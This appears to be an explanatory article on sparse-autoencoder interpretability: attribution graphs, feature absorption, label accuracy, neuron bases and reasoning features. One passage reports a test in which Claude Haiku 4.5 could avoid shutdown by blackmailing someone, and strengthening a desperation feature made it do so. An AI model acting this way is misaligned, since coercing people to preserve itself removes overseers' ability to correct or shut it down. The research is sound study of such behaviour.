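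### Do the edges predict what happens?

Der and colleagues tested individual edges on a much larger scale. They took 300 new conversations, 100 each with two, four and six turns, and built three graphs for each conversation, one with each kind of SAE. In every graph they tested the 40 strongest edges between layers, for a total of 36,000 interventions. For each edge, they added one unit of the source feature's direction at every token of its turn and measured the change in the target feature's raw score.

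The direction of the change matched the sign of the edge close to 100% of the time on average, and at least 95% of the time in every graph. The size of the change matched the strength of the edge less closely. The ordinary SAE had the highest rank correlation, which measures whether stronger edges had larger effects, and the nested SAE had the highest linear correlation. The turn-averaged SAE, which produces the most compact graphs, was weaker on both. The correlations also fell as conversations got longer. Der and colleagues attribute this to indirect and nonlinear effects, which a slope leaves out and which build up over longer texts.

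Some of the disagreement comes from the test itself. An edge's weight includes the source feature's activation, but every intervention added one unit. If two features have the same slope and activations of 1 and 10, their edges differ tenfold while their measured effects are equal, so the correlation would be below 1 even if every slope were perfect. However, adding one unit is a fairly easy test of a slope, and removing a strongly active feature may be a much larger change. Both case studies also have 14 turns, counting each paragraph of the system prompt as one, which is well beyond the lengths the researchers checked.

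Ameisen and colleagues had earlier compared the estimated influence of one feature on another with the effect of ablating the first, and found a rank correlation of 0.72. They also tested whether the simplified model behind their graphs responds to changes as the real model does. One layer after a change, the two responses had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means exactly the same direction. The differences grew with each layer, and the sizes of the effects became inaccurate faster than their directions. An edge between neighbouring layers is therefore more reliable than one that spans half the model.

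### Linking features by similarity

Researchers can also link features without using gradients or any text. In *Analyze Feature Flow to Enhance Interpretation and Steering in Language Models*, Laptev, Balagansky and colleagues (2025) match each feature to the features with the most similar directions in the previous layer and in the attention and MLP outputs. In Gemma 2 2B, removing the closest match switched off the later feature more often than removing a random one of the five closest. The similarity of two features' directions therefore gives some information about whether one affects the other.

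Decoder cosine similarity misses many relationships between features, though. *Where Decoder Cosine Similarity Fails for SAE Feature Flow Discovery* (Droste, Adriano and colleagues, 2026) studies cases where a feature already in the residual stream and a feature in an MLP block's output together predict a third feature. For example, a feature for bridges and a feature for opening dates might together produce the 1930s feature without resembling it. The researchers removed the MLP feature wherever it and the residual stream feature were both active, and called the effect strong if the third feature changed by at least two of its standard deviations.

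In Pythia-160M, a small open model, 38,125 of the 262,735 candidates had a strong effect. In 88% of these, neither of the first two features had a cosine similarity of 0.7 or more with the third. When the MLP feature was that similar to the third, 70% of the candidates had a strong effect, compared with 14.5% overall. High similarity is therefore a good sign of a link, but its absence is hardly evidence against one. In a partial check on Gemma 3 4B, only 54% of the strong effects fell below the threshold.

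### When a small change reshuffles the features

Gradients have a different weakness when the SAE keeps only its k highest scores. A feature just below the cutoff has an activation of zero, but a tiny rise in its score can make its activation jump to the level of the cutoff. A gradient measured before the rise can't show this jump.

Suppose a TopK SAE keeps two features. At the token "in", the years feature scores 4.0, the bridges feature 2.1 and the 1930s feature 2.0. Removing a feature in the previous layer then lowers the bridges score by 0.2 and raises the 1930s score by 0.1:

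| Feature | Activation before | Predicted by the graph | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| four-digit years | 4.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| bridges and landmarks | 2.1 | 1.9 | 0 |
| the 1930s | 0 | 0 | 2.1 |

The graph predicts a slight fall in one feature, while on a heat map one cell would go blank and another would light up.

Li (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin*, tested five pairs of public TopK SAEs on neighbouring layers of small Pythia models. Zeroing one active feature changed which features were selected at the next layer in 74–89% of cases, and reducing it by a tenth did so in 19–25%. When zeroing a feature changed the selection, the features that entered or left accounted for 73–84% of the total change, measured by squared size.

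The remedy is to add the predicted changes to the scores of all features, including the inactive ones, and apply the TopK rule again to select which are active. In the toy example, this gives the exact answer. Li calls the result a margin graph and scores each prediction by its error relative to the true change, so that 0 is perfect and predicting no change scores 1. On one pair of SAEs for Pythia-70M, selecting again cut the median error from 0.739 to 0.121. For a pair of ReLU SAEs, which have no such cutoff, the error was only 0.075 without selecting again and 0.022 with it. The slopes were therefore fairly accurate, and most of the error came from the jumps.

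Der and colleagues' test doesn't cover this problem because it measured raw scores, not the activations that remain after selection. In their BatchTopK SAEs, one feature's score doesn't affect whether another is selected, but a feature's activation can still jump when its score crosses the fixed threshold.

### Better at predicting features, worse at predicting the answer

The margin graph predicts feature activations more accurately than the ordinary graph, but in a test by Li it was worse at predicting effects on the model's output. The test used sentences in which the model has to choose the verb form that agrees with the subject. It compared the true effect of removing a feature with the effect of inserting each graph's predicted activations into the model. The effect was the change in the correct verb's logit minus the change in the incorrect verb's logit. Over 4,893 interventions, the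 average error was 0.146 with the ordinary graph and 0.285 with the margin graph. Predicting no change gave an error of 0.237, which is lower than the margin graph's.

Both results can be true because the features only describe the model's vector, and the description can change much more than the vector does. In the toy example, the SAE first described part of the vector as 2.1 units of "bridges" and then as 2.1 units of "the 1930s". If the two directions are at right angles, the rebuilt vector moves by about 3 units, but the model's real vector may have moved by only a fraction of that.

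The reconstruction error is the real vector minus the rebuilt one, so when the rebuilt vector jumps, the error jumps the opposite way and cancels most of the movement. Li's test inserted the new features but kept the old reconstruction error, so nothing cancelled the jump. The ordinary graph happened to avoid this problem because it kept the same selection of features. In the public TopK pairs, the features that entered or left the selection typically produced a change 1.25 to 1.72 times as large as the change in the model's own vector.

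The output test covered one task and one pair of SAEs in a model with only 70 million parameters, so the exact errors may not carry over to larger models. But the cancellation follows from how any TopK SAE works, and it affects comparisons of heat maps made before and after an intervention. A cell may go blank only because its feature's activation fell from just above the cutoff to just below it.

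The reconstruction error also matters when effects pass through several layers. When Li predicted features two layers later by converting the predicted change into features at the middle layer and passing on only those, the error was 0.884 with the ordinary graph. Following the gradient through both layers without stopping at the features reduced the error to 0.053. An attribution map also uses a gradient that runs straight through the model to the output, so it may estimate a feature's total effect better than a chain of feature-to-feature edges, although it can't show the route that effect takes.

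### What a feature connects to

The edges can also help distinguish features that look alike in a heat map. Goel, Kauvar and Turner (2026), three Anthropic researchers, give an example in *Downstream Connections Predict Which Features Will Steer Model Behavior*. They asked a Claude model for the colour of grass, and two transcoder features for green were active on the same token of the question. The two features had similar example texts and promoted similar output words. Suppressing one changed the answer from "Green" to "Red", but suppressing the other did nothing.

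The first feature fed mainly into features for the hexadecimal colour codes used in web design, and the second fed into features for naming colours, including one that makes the model write "green". This suggested that the first feature would matter when the model had to give a hex code. When the researchers asked for the hex value of green, suppressing that feature changed the answer from 00FF00 to 0000FF, the code for blue.

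To find these connections, they used a measure from Ameisen and colleagues called target-weighted expected residual attribution, or TWERA. For an earlier feature i and a later feature j, it is:

TWERA = V × E[aᵢaⱼ] / E[aⱼ]

V measures how closely the direction that i writes matches the direction that j reads, and E is the average over a large collection of text. Among millions of features, many pairs match by accident but are never active together. For these pairs, the average of aᵢaⱼ is zero, which removes the connection from the list. Ameisen and colleagues warn that the measure handles inhibition badly. A feature that reliably switches another off is seldom active alongside it, so that connection tends to disappear too.

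Goel and colleagues then collected ten groups of three to five similar-looking features. In each group, only one feature changed the answer to a given prompt when suppressed. They asked Claude Opus 4.7 to rank the features in each group by how likely each was to be that one. A score of 0 means Claude always ranked the right feature first, and random ordering would average 0.5.

| Information about each feature | Score |
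|---|---|
| Example texts | 0.457 |
| Example texts and promoted words | 0.446 |
| Example texts and downstream features | 0.381 |
| All three | 0.355 |

In a group of five, the best score ranks the right feature at position 2.4 on average, compared with 3 for random ordering. The gain is modest, but the test used only ten groups, all deliberately difficult, and Anthropic presents the work as preliminary. Using example texts alone was barely better than chance. Feature labels usually come from such texts, which is a reason for caution when reading a heat map.

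The researchers also looked at several features for desperation in a test where Claude Haiku 4.5 could avoid being shut down by blackmailing someone. The model normally recognised the test and refused. Only one feature had connections that suggested acting on desperation rather than discussing it, and it was the only one that made the model blackmail someone when strengthened.

Other steering studies also suggest that a clear meaning is a poor guide to a feature's effect. In *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025), the correlation between features' interpretability and their usefulness for steering disappeared or became negative among the most useful features. *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects* (2026) used statistics collected without steering to predict side effects. The predictions worked well for three models but weakly for Gemma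 2 2B, and the most informative statistics varied with the model and the SAE.

### How far to trust an estimate

A first-order estimate is most reliable for predicting the direction of a strong effect between nearby layers when the change is small. It also ranks candidates reasonably well, but it is less accurate for longer texts and more distant layers. It is not suited to predicting which features of a TopK SAE will switch on or off. Repeating the TopK selection after the change helps with this, but it helps less for larger interventions. When Li removed all 16 active features from the Pythia-70M pair, the margin graph's error was 0.670, slightly worse than the ordinary graph's 0.631.

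Once a graph has reduced thousands of features to a few dozen, there is little reason to keep relying on estimates of their effects. On a modern graphics processor, Li calculated the exact effects of 48 interventions on the next layer's features in 2.9 milliseconds, while estimating them with the margin graph took 10.3 milliseconds. Checking the effect on the answer takes longer because the rest of the model has to run too, but it still requires little computation for a few dozen features.

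## Testing the features and their labels

Exact reruns measure how much a feature affects an answer, but they only cover features the SAE has learned, and they don't show whether a feature's label is right. Researchers who test the features and labels directly have found cells that stay dark when the concept is present, information that no row represents, and labels that describe the wrong thing.

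### When a feature stays silent

In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) used a spelling task to study absorption, in which a narrow feature fires in place of a general one. They gave Gemma 2 2B prompts ending in a word followed by "has the first letter:" and looked for features that detect each letter. In one SAE with 16,000 features, a "starts with S" feature identified such words fairly well (F1 score of 0.81). In a prompt containing several words that start with S, it was active on all of them except "short", where a feature for the word "short" was active instead.

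The model could still spell "short", so it had to represent the first letter somewhere. To find where, the researchers trained a probe, a simple classifier that learns which direction in the model's vectors marks words starting with S. The "short" feature pointed only slightly in that direction, about a fifth as much as the "starts with S" feature did. But it was about five times as active, so it contributed a similar amount. Ablating the "short" feature had by far the largest effect on the model's preference for the letter S. When the researchers first removed the probe's direction from the feature, ablating the rest had no significant effect.

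Training for sparsity encourages absorption. Suppose that the vector at "short" is the sum of two directions of length 1 at right angles, one for "starts with S" and one for the word itself. An SAE can rebuild it with two features:

- separate features: activations of 1 and 1, so the L1 penalty is 2
- one combined feature: a single activation of √2, so the L1 penalty is about 1.41

Both rebuild the vector perfectly, but the combined feature incurs a smaller sparsity penalty. The general feature survives because the SAE still uses it for other words. Chanin and colleagues produced the effect in an artificial dataset where a general concept occurred in 25% of examples and a narrow one in 5%, always together with the general one. The SAE learned a general feature that did not fire when the narrow concept was present, so it missed a fifth of the examples in which it should have fired.

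To measure absorption in real SAEs, the researchers looked for words that the probe classified correctly but that activated none of the features for the correct letter. They counted a word as a case of absorption if one other feature had a much larger ablation effect than the rest and pointed partly in the probe's direction. The absorption rate is the number of these cases divided by the number of words the probe classified correctly. Every SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones for Gemma 2 2B, had some absorption, and the rate was higher in wider and sparser SAEs. The method probably undercounts absorption, because it leaves out cases where several features share the absorbed information or where the general feature fires only weakly.

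On an activation map, the "starts with S" row would be blank at "short", just as it would be at a word starting with T. An attribution map for the answer "S" should be more informative, because the row for the "short" feature would be bright. But that feature's label doesn't mention spelling, so a reader might not understand why the feature mattered.

Absorption is only one reason a feature can fail to activate when expected. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, tested for such failures whatever their cause. For each feature, they collected 15 texts that activated it and had a language model write ten similar ones. The model was given only the texts, so a bad label couldn't affect the result. A feature's sensitivity is the share of the new texts that activate it.

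Most of the features tested in a million-feature SAE for Gemma 2 2B did well. However, of the 1,347 features that scored at least 0.9 on a standard test of interpretability, 82 were active on half or fewer of the new texts, including 23 that were active on a fifth or fewer. Flaws in the new texts don't seem to explain this. Human annotators, who didn't know where each text came from, judged 79% of the new texts that had failed to activate a feature to be indistinguishable from its real examples, compared with 83% for the real examples themselves.

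These numbers cover only features that appeared often enough to test and stayed active when the researchers cut the texts to short snippets. These criteria excluded 79% of the features in this SAE, so the sensitivity of features that are rare or need a long context is unknown. Even among the clearest features, about one in 16 would have a blank row on at least half of the texts where a reader would expect it to be active. A blank "harmful requests" row therefore doesn't show that the response contains nothing harmful. Low sensitivity does not make the bright cells in a row less reliable.

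### Information without a row

No row represents the reconstruction error, which is larger than the usual percentages suggest because they are based on squared lengths. For example, Der and colleagues' ordinary SAE has a 16% error, which means the error vector is 40% as long as the original vector, since √0.16 = 0.4.

How much the error matters to an answer depends on its direction. With e for the error and g for the gradient of the answer's log-probability, the estimated effect of the whole vector splits into:

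g · x = g · b + Σᵢ fᵢ(g · dᵢ) + g · e

A map can therefore include a row for the error with almost no extra computation. This row shows how much the labelled rows leave out, but doesn't identify what is missing. In the toy map, the bridges and years features had attributions of 1.0 and 1.5 at "in". If the error had an attribution of 2.0, the labelled rows would account for only 2.5 of the total 4.5, excluding the constant b. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* similarly considers the error alongside the features when selecting what to include in the explanation.

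The size of the SAE and the rule for ranking rows, both chosen before anyone looks at a response, also affect which concepts get rows. Larger SAEs split features, sometimes in ways that are easy to understand. Chanin and colleagues, for example, found one feature for tokens starting with a lower-case "l" and another for those starting with a capital "L". Each of the narrower features is active on fewer tokens, so a map that ranks rows by total activation could leave out both.

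The features an SAE learns also depend partly on chance, because training starts from random weights. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, compared SAEs that differed only in these starting weights. When two SAEs with about 131,000 features each were trained on an MLP block of Llama 3 8B, only 30% of the features appeared in both. The others may still be accurate descriptions, since the same vectors can be divided up in several good ways. But if a conclusion depends on one row, it is worth checking whether a second SAE has a similar feature that is active in the same place.

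### How accurate the labels are

Researchers score a label by how well it predicts the feature's activity. Three common scores run from 0 to 1, with 0.5 for guessing:

- **Detection:** a judge model reads the label and a mixture of texts, and decides which texts activate the feature.
- **Fuzzing:** the judge sees texts that do activate the feature, with some tokens marked, and decides whether the marked tokens are the active ones.
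- **Embedding:** an embedding model measures whether the label is closer in meaning to texts that activate the feature than to other texts.

If someone labelled the years feature "articles about history", the detection score might be good, because such articles contain many years. The fuzzing score would be poor, because the label doesn't identify the words that activate the feature. The labels on a heat map have to be accurate for individual tokens, so the fuzzing score is more relevant.

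In *DECODE*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) investigated whether bad labels come from the labelling model or from the SAE. They had three language models label each of the 16,384 features of an SAE for Gemma 2 9B. Three interpretability researchers then used a visual tool that displayed the labels, the scores and 20 example texts per feature. Each researcher classified roughly 90 to 110 features by hand in about two hours, and software extended their judgments to the rest.

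| Judgment | Expert 1 | Expert 2 | Expert 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label fits | 51.3% | 46.2% | 44.7% |
| No coherent pattern in the texts | 43.5% | 45.0% | 46.5% |
| Label misses a pattern in spelling or wording | 0.4% | 7.2% | 5.0% |
| Label misses the topic, tone or other context | 4.5% | 1.5% | 3.6% |
| Two features divide one concept arbitrarily | 0.3% | 0.1% | 0.3% |

All three experts blamed the SAE for most of the failures. A better labelling model could fix only the failures in the third and fourth rows of the table, which cover 5–9% of all features. Any specific label would be misleading for the features without a coherent pattern.

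The arbitrary divisions were rare but hard to notice. One expert found a feature that was active on words starting with "sta", such as "station" and "Stanford", but not on "state", which had its own feature. Each label looked accurate by itself, and the expert saw the problem only when comparing the two features.

The percentages are rough, because nearly all of them come from the software. To check the results, one researcher classified 233 features more slowly, with help from a language model. Measured against these classifications, the experts' own judgments had F1 scores of 0.60 to 0.65, averaged over the five categories, while the software's had scores of 0.23 to 0.29. Combining all three experts raised the overall score from about 0.4 to 0.62. The agreement on the main cause of failure is more convincing than the exact split between categories.

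Automatic scores were a poor substitute for the experts. A rule with default cutoffs for the scores and for the similarity between features accepted the labels of 58% of the features that the reference classified as having no coherent pattern. It identified only 10% of these features as incoherent, while the experts identified 67–87%. A high score next to a row's label therefore doesn't guarantee that the feature has a clear meaning.

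### What a feature writes

Some features may look incoherent only because researchers study the inputs that activate them instead of their effect on the output. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their category for noisy features may include some that are better described by that effect.

In *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, Liu and Deng (2026) looked for such effects in the model's weights, without running text through the model. They multiplied each feature's direction by the unembedding, the matrix that turns the final vector into a score for every possible next token. A feature passed if its influence was concentrated on few tokens and the ten tokens it promoted most were similar in spelling and meaning. One feature that passed promotes "perfect", "flawless" and "perfección".

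On average across the layers, 24% of the features in Gemma 2 2B and 26% in Gemma 2 9B passed. In both models, the share was highest in the early and late layers. In Llama 3.1 8B, almost no features passed in the first layers, but more than half did in the last. Many of the early features in Llama instead matched a coherent group of input tokens, so they seem to recognise words rather than predict them.

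The figure of about a quarter depends on the cutoffs, which Liu and Deng set at the median of one layer for each of the three measures. The changes with depth are more robust, since they hardly varied when the researchers moved the cutoffs. The test is also strict enough that a feature that promotes the names of many cities could fail because the names are spelled differently.

To check whether the weights predict real effects, Liu and Deng ablated 100 passing features per layer in two models. They compared each with a feature that failed the test, was active at the same token and wrote a direction of similar length. The passing feature had the larger effect on its predicted token in 88–100% of the pairs. Ablating the passing features changed that token's logit by a median of 0.8 to 7.1, compared with 0.02 to 0.13 for the failing features.

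They also found features that mainly affect attention in the next layer, either by changing which earlier tokens a token attends to or by making later tokens attend to it. Such a feature can be important even if the texts that activate it have little in common and it promotes no particular word, but its row would probably have a vague label. A map would be more informative, especially for the late layers, if each row had two labels, one for what activates the feature and one for what it promotes.

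### Steering as a test of labels

Steering is another check. If a feature represents coffee, strengthening it should make the model write more about coffee. Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026), in *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, tried this with public SAEs for all 32 layers of Llama 3.1 8B. A feature labelled "mentions of coffee and related terms" was active on coffee words in English, German and Japanese, and strengthening it changed the model's answer about its favourite drink from a margarita to coffee.

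Another feature, labelled "references to coffee", was also active on "coffin". When the researchers suppressed it, "casket" replaced "coffin" in a sentence about a funeral. The feature apparently represents the letters "coff", which begin both "coffee" and "coffin". The steering result matched the activations, but the label was wrong. Two features in other layers had the same label but different activations and effects.

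Labels were also a poor guide to the differences between similar features. Layer 18 had five coffee features, with labels such as "references to cafés and coffee culture" and "references to drinks, particularly wine and coffee". The researchers chose ten words or phrases to fit each label, but the matching feature scored highest in only two of the five groups. The drinks feature didn't activate on the word "coffee" alone, but it did activate after "cup of", including in "cup of poison". Someone reading a map might take these five rows to show distinctions that the features don't track.

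Other features were active on almost every token. One labelled as referring to climate change was active on 96.67% of tokens, so the heat map of nearly every response would have a bright row labelled as climate change. A density filter would remove this feature.

Steering was sometimes unreliable. Slightly strengthening a tennis feature changed the model's favourite sport from baseball to soccer, and the model wrote about tennis only when the researchers doubled the strength. Steering worked best in the middle layers and tended to produce chaotic text in early layers and little change in late ones. If steering fails, the layer or strength may be wrong, even if the feature is important and well labelled.

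Ronge and colleagues point out that their examples are not representative, and they don't estimate how often such failures occur. Their study is still a good reason to try a few test sentences on any feature that is central to an explanation. Typing "coffin" into a feature browser takes a few seconds and would have shown that the label was wrong.

### Which faults a better SAE would fix

Some of these faults belong to particular SAEs and will shrink as training improves. Larger SAEs reconstruct the vectors more accurately and have features for more rare concepts, and their features score better on automatic tests of interpretability.

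Larger SAEs do worse in other ways, however. Absorption increases with width, and Tian and colleagues found that average sensitivity fell as SAEs grew, in all seven designs they tested. Allowing more active features per token reduces absorption but makes features less precise. In the spelling task, no SAE matched the probe. SAEs with few active features missed many words that started with the right letter, and those with many fired on too many words that didn't.

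Changes to the training objective are more promising. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues, 2025) describes SAEs in which small subsets of the features must rebuild the vector on their own, much like Der and colleagues' nested SAE. General features must therefore work without the narrow ones, which greatly reduces absorption but makes reconstruction slightly worse. Kim and colleagues suggest retraining the SAE to deal with incoherent features, but they didn't test this.

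### Using neurons as rows

A more radical answer is to use the model's own neurons instead of an SAE. The evidence for the usual objection, that neurons mix unrelated concepts, has become less clear.

*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* compares neurons with SAE features in Llama 3.1 8B. Earlier comparisons had mostly used the output of an MLP block, which sums the neurons' contributions. Measuring the neurons' own activations instead made the explanations about 100 times smaller, and a better attribution method closed the remaining gap with SAE features. When every other neuron was set to its average, about 200 neurons were enough to reproduce nearly all of the model's preference for the correct singular or plural verb.

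The researchers also studied how the model answers a question about the capital of the state containing Dallas. They found 257 neurons with high attributions and selected 23 with meaningful descriptions, which formed six groups, including "Texas", "say a capital" and "say Austin". Steering five of the six groups changed the model's top answer in a way that fitted the group's supposed role. Suppressing "Texas", for example, made the model answer with the capital of another state. But the researchers chose the 23 neurons by hand, and they acknowledge that such explanations still involve too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

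In October 2026, Cammarata, of Goodfire, went further in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* and argued that most neurons had never been arbitrary mixtures. He thinks that an image-model neuron that responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars detects a V shape, though researchers had long cited it as a mixture of unrelated concepts. He also describes a language-model neuron that responds to "iy", "diy" and "do it yourself", where each meaning seems to have grown out of the one before.

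In current language models, a neuron's activation can be positive or negative, and the two signs, called poles, can have different meanings. According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher*, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of the poles in Qwen3-32B have one main job and 7% have two related jobs, while 2–4% are still unexplained. Kim and colleagues found that only about half of the SAE features in their study had fitting labels, but they required a label to fit all of a feature's example texts, whereas Cammarata allows a main job to have small offshoots.

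Cammarata calls the audit preliminary and the essay a working hypothesis. Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, objects that the essay defines a single meaning too loosely and that several of its examples still look mixed. The blogger thezvi adds that the figures for neurons understood, 1.7% in 2023 and 90% now, aren't directly comparable, because the older one comes from GPT-2 XL, a much earlier model. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports that Cammarata now judges about 70% of a random sample of 500 neurons in GPT-2 XL to have one main meaning. It also reports Nanda's concern that neurons with simple meanings could do something unexpected in combination.

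Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, support part of Cammarata's case by looking at what neurons output instead of what activates them. In about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B adds the name "John" for two inputs that have little else in common, the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel. An automatic description of when the neuron is active doesn't mention "John", so neuron labels can fail in the same way as feature labels.

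Researchers also disagree about how many neurons matter at once. Goodfire's technical follow-up, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), describes neurons as sparse. In one Qwen model, the loss rose by just 2.9% when only the 320 most active of 4,096 available neurons were kept in each layer, along with a part of the layer that is always on. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) allowed the same rise in loss in 23 models. From the smallest to the largest Gemma 3 model, the share of neurons needed at each token fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, but the number needed rose about twentyfold. Larger models may have clearer neurons, but a heat map of them would need more rows.

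The main gain from using neurons as rows is that nothing is missing from the MLP block. Its output is exactly the sum of each neuron's activation times the direction it writes:

MLP(x) = Σⱼ hⱼwⱼ

There is no reconstruction error and no absorption caused by an SAE's sparsity penalty. The rows don't depend on an SAE's size or random starting weights. Researchers can draw the same kind of map at any point in the model's training without first training an SAE for that point.

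The main drawback of neuron maps is that they are harder to read. SAEs typically have 50 to 130 active features per token, far fewer than the 320 neurons per layer in Goodfire's test. Most of the other neurons are slightly active too, so a neuron map has few blank cells, and someone has to choose a cutoff. Negative activations need a second colour or separate rows. A concept such as Texas can be spread over several neurons, which researchers have to find and group.

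A neuron map also covers less of the computation at a given point. An SAE on the residual stream can show everything that has been added there so far, including information that attention has just copied from the question. The neurons of one MLP block show only what that block adds. If attention copies information about the bridge to the token "in", a residual-stream map can show it there, but a neuron map shows it only if some neuron responds to it. SAE features are still more convenient for a quick overview of a response, but neurons are more useful for checking whether an explanation depends on how a particular SAE divides up the model's vectors.

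## Whether the maps show reasoning or wording

Labels for kinds of thinking are harder to check than labels for topics, whether the rows are SAE features or neurons. Suppose a model answers the question about the Golden Gate Bridge with "It opened in 1936. However, that was the Bay Bridge. It was 1937." A feature labelled "reconsidering" is bright at "However". It may track the change of mind or only the word, and this response can't distinguish the two because they occur together. Two other responses could:

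| Response | If the feature tracks the word | If it tracks reconsidering |
|---|---|---|
| It opened in 1936. However, that was the Bay Bridge. It was 1937. | bright | bright |
| It opened in 1936. I was thinking of the Bay Bridge. It was 1937. | blank | bright |
| It opened in 1937. However you cross it, the view is good. | bright | blank |

The problem is worst for reasoning models, which write long chains of reasoning before they answer and often use words like "wait" and "however".

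### Finding features through reasoning words

Galichin, Dontsov and colleagues (2026), in *I Have Covered All the Bases Here*, looked for reasoning features in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a small reasoning model. They trained an SAE with 65,536 features on layer 19, using chat conversations and written-out reasoning in equal parts.

The researchers first needed a list of words that mark reasoning. They compared word frequencies in DeepSeek-R1's reasoning with those in reference solutions to the same problems, and removed words that are also very common in books. From the rest they chose ten: "alternatively", "hmm", "maybe", "wait", "perhaps", "let me", "therefore", "however", "but" and "another".

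Their ReasonScore measures how much more a feature contributes near these words than elsewhere:

ReasonScoreᵢ = Hᵢ^α × μᵢ(R) / Σⱼ μⱼ(R) − μᵢ(O) / Σⱼ μⱼ(O)

R contains the tokens around the reasoning words, from two before to three after, and O contains all other tokens. μᵢ is the average activation of feature i on a set, and the sums run over all features. Each fraction is therefore the feature's share of all activation on that set. Hᵢ measures how evenly the feature's activation is spread over the ten words:

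Hᵢ = −(1 / ln 10) Σᵣ pᵢ(r) ln pᵢ(r)

Here pᵢ(r) is the proportion that falls around word r. H is 1 for a perfectly even spread and 0 if only one word activates the feature. The exponent α, set to 0.7, controls how much an uneven spread lowers the score.

Suppose a feature has 0.2% of all activation near the reasoning words and 0.05% elsewhere. If the activation near the reasoning words is spread evenly over all ten, the score is 0.2 − 0.05 = 0.15 percentage points. If two words share it equally, H is 0.30 and the score falls to about 0.04. If the feature is active only around "however", the first term is zero and the score is −0.05.

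ReasonScore excludes features that detect only a single word. But a feature that was active on all ten of the score's words, regardless of their role in the sentence, would score very well. Because ReasonScore selects features by wording, other evidence is needed to link them to reasoning.

Galichin and colleagues read the texts that activated the 200 highest-scoring features. They judged that 46 of these features corresponded to uncertainty, exploring alternatives or reflecting on earlier steps, and found many of the others too ambiguous to classify.

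The researchers also checked whether these features exist in the base model, Llama 3.1 8B. An SAE trained on that model had none of the 46, and further training on reasoning text produced only 4% of them. With both the reasoning text and the reasoning model, 51–60% appeared. This is evidence against the simplest word-based explanation, because the base model processed the same text. However, SAEs often learn different features even from the same model, so a missing match is fairly weak evidence.

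### Amplifying the features

The researchers then steered with the 46 features, adding each one at twice its highest normal activation while the model wrote. On MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, nine features raised accuracy by at least half a percentage point, 29 changed it little or lowered it by up to two points, and eight lowered it by more than two and up to four points.

They tested the nine best features, and one that shortened the reasoning, on two more benchmarks: AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, and GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. The table below gives scores for seven of the ten features, based on the majority answer from four attempts. The last column gives the change in average reasoning length on the three benchmarks, in the same order.

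| Feature amplified | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond | Change in length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 53.3% | 93.2% | 50.0% | – |
| 3942 | 56.7% | 93.0% | 46.5% | −10%, −13%, −15% |
| 4395 | 56.7% | 95.4% | 52.0% | +19%, +5%, +8% |
| 16441 | 60.0% | 95.0% | 54.0% | +13%, +5%, +5% |
| 16778 | 56.7% | 94.0% | 51.0% | +14%, +21%, +14% |
| 25953 | 60.0% | 94.2% | 53.0% | +3%, +8%, +3% |
| 46691 | 56.7% | 94.2% | 54.0% | +13%, +8%, +1% |
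| 61104 | 66.7% | 95.0% | 53.0% | −3%, −8%, −5% |

Amplifying feature 16778 lengthened the reasoning by 14–21%, as did amplifying most of the other features to some degree. Amplifying six of the seven features improved the score on every benchmark. But longer reasoning doesn't explain all the gains. Amplifying feature 61104, which the researchers associate with uncertainty, gave the largest gain on AIME but shortened the reasoning on all three benchmarks.

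The gains are also uncertain. AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, so the rise from 53.3% to 66.7% means four more problems solved, and four of the seven features added only one. The researchers had picked nine of the ten features for their accuracy on MATH-500, so luck probably accounts for some of the improvement on that benchmark. They also compared steering only with an unsteered model. Amplifying random features at the same strength would show whether the gains are specific to the chosen features.

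### Putting the words into other text

Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, set a stricter standard. A genuine reasoning feature should be active on reasoning, inactive on other text that contains the same phrases, and still active when someone rewords the reasoning.

For each model and layer, the researchers compared ordinary web text with two collections of reasoning, one on difficult mathematics problems (s1K) and one on general questions. They cut all texts to 64 tokens, took each feature's maximum activation, and kept up to 100 features whose maximum activations differed most between reasoning and web text.

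In the token injection test, they found the tokens that activated each feature most strongly and inserted three of them into web text. They also tried pairs and triples of neighbouring tokens, for a total of eight methods, and used whichever had the largest effect. They measured the effect with Cohen's d:

d = (average activation with the words − average without them) / standard deviation

If the average rises from 2 to 5 and the standard deviation is 3, d is 1. Ma and colleagues called a feature token-driven to some degree if d was at least 0.2, and fully token-driven if d was at least 0.8. The ranges below cover the layers and both reasoning collections.

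| Model | Layers | At least a small effect | Large effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 17, 22, 27 | 45–83% | 23–54% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 17, 22, 27 | 72–90% | 39–66% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 19 | 59–77% | 25–46% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 16 | 67–83% | 26–37% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 21 | 43–46% | 6–8% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 13 | 43–56% | 1–2% |

The main result, that 45–90% of features were token-driven, covers the first three models and includes small effects. Large effects were much less common, especially in the Gemma 2 models. For DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, the researchers used the SAE from Galichin and colleagues but chose features with their own method, so the test doesn't show how many of the 46 features would fail.

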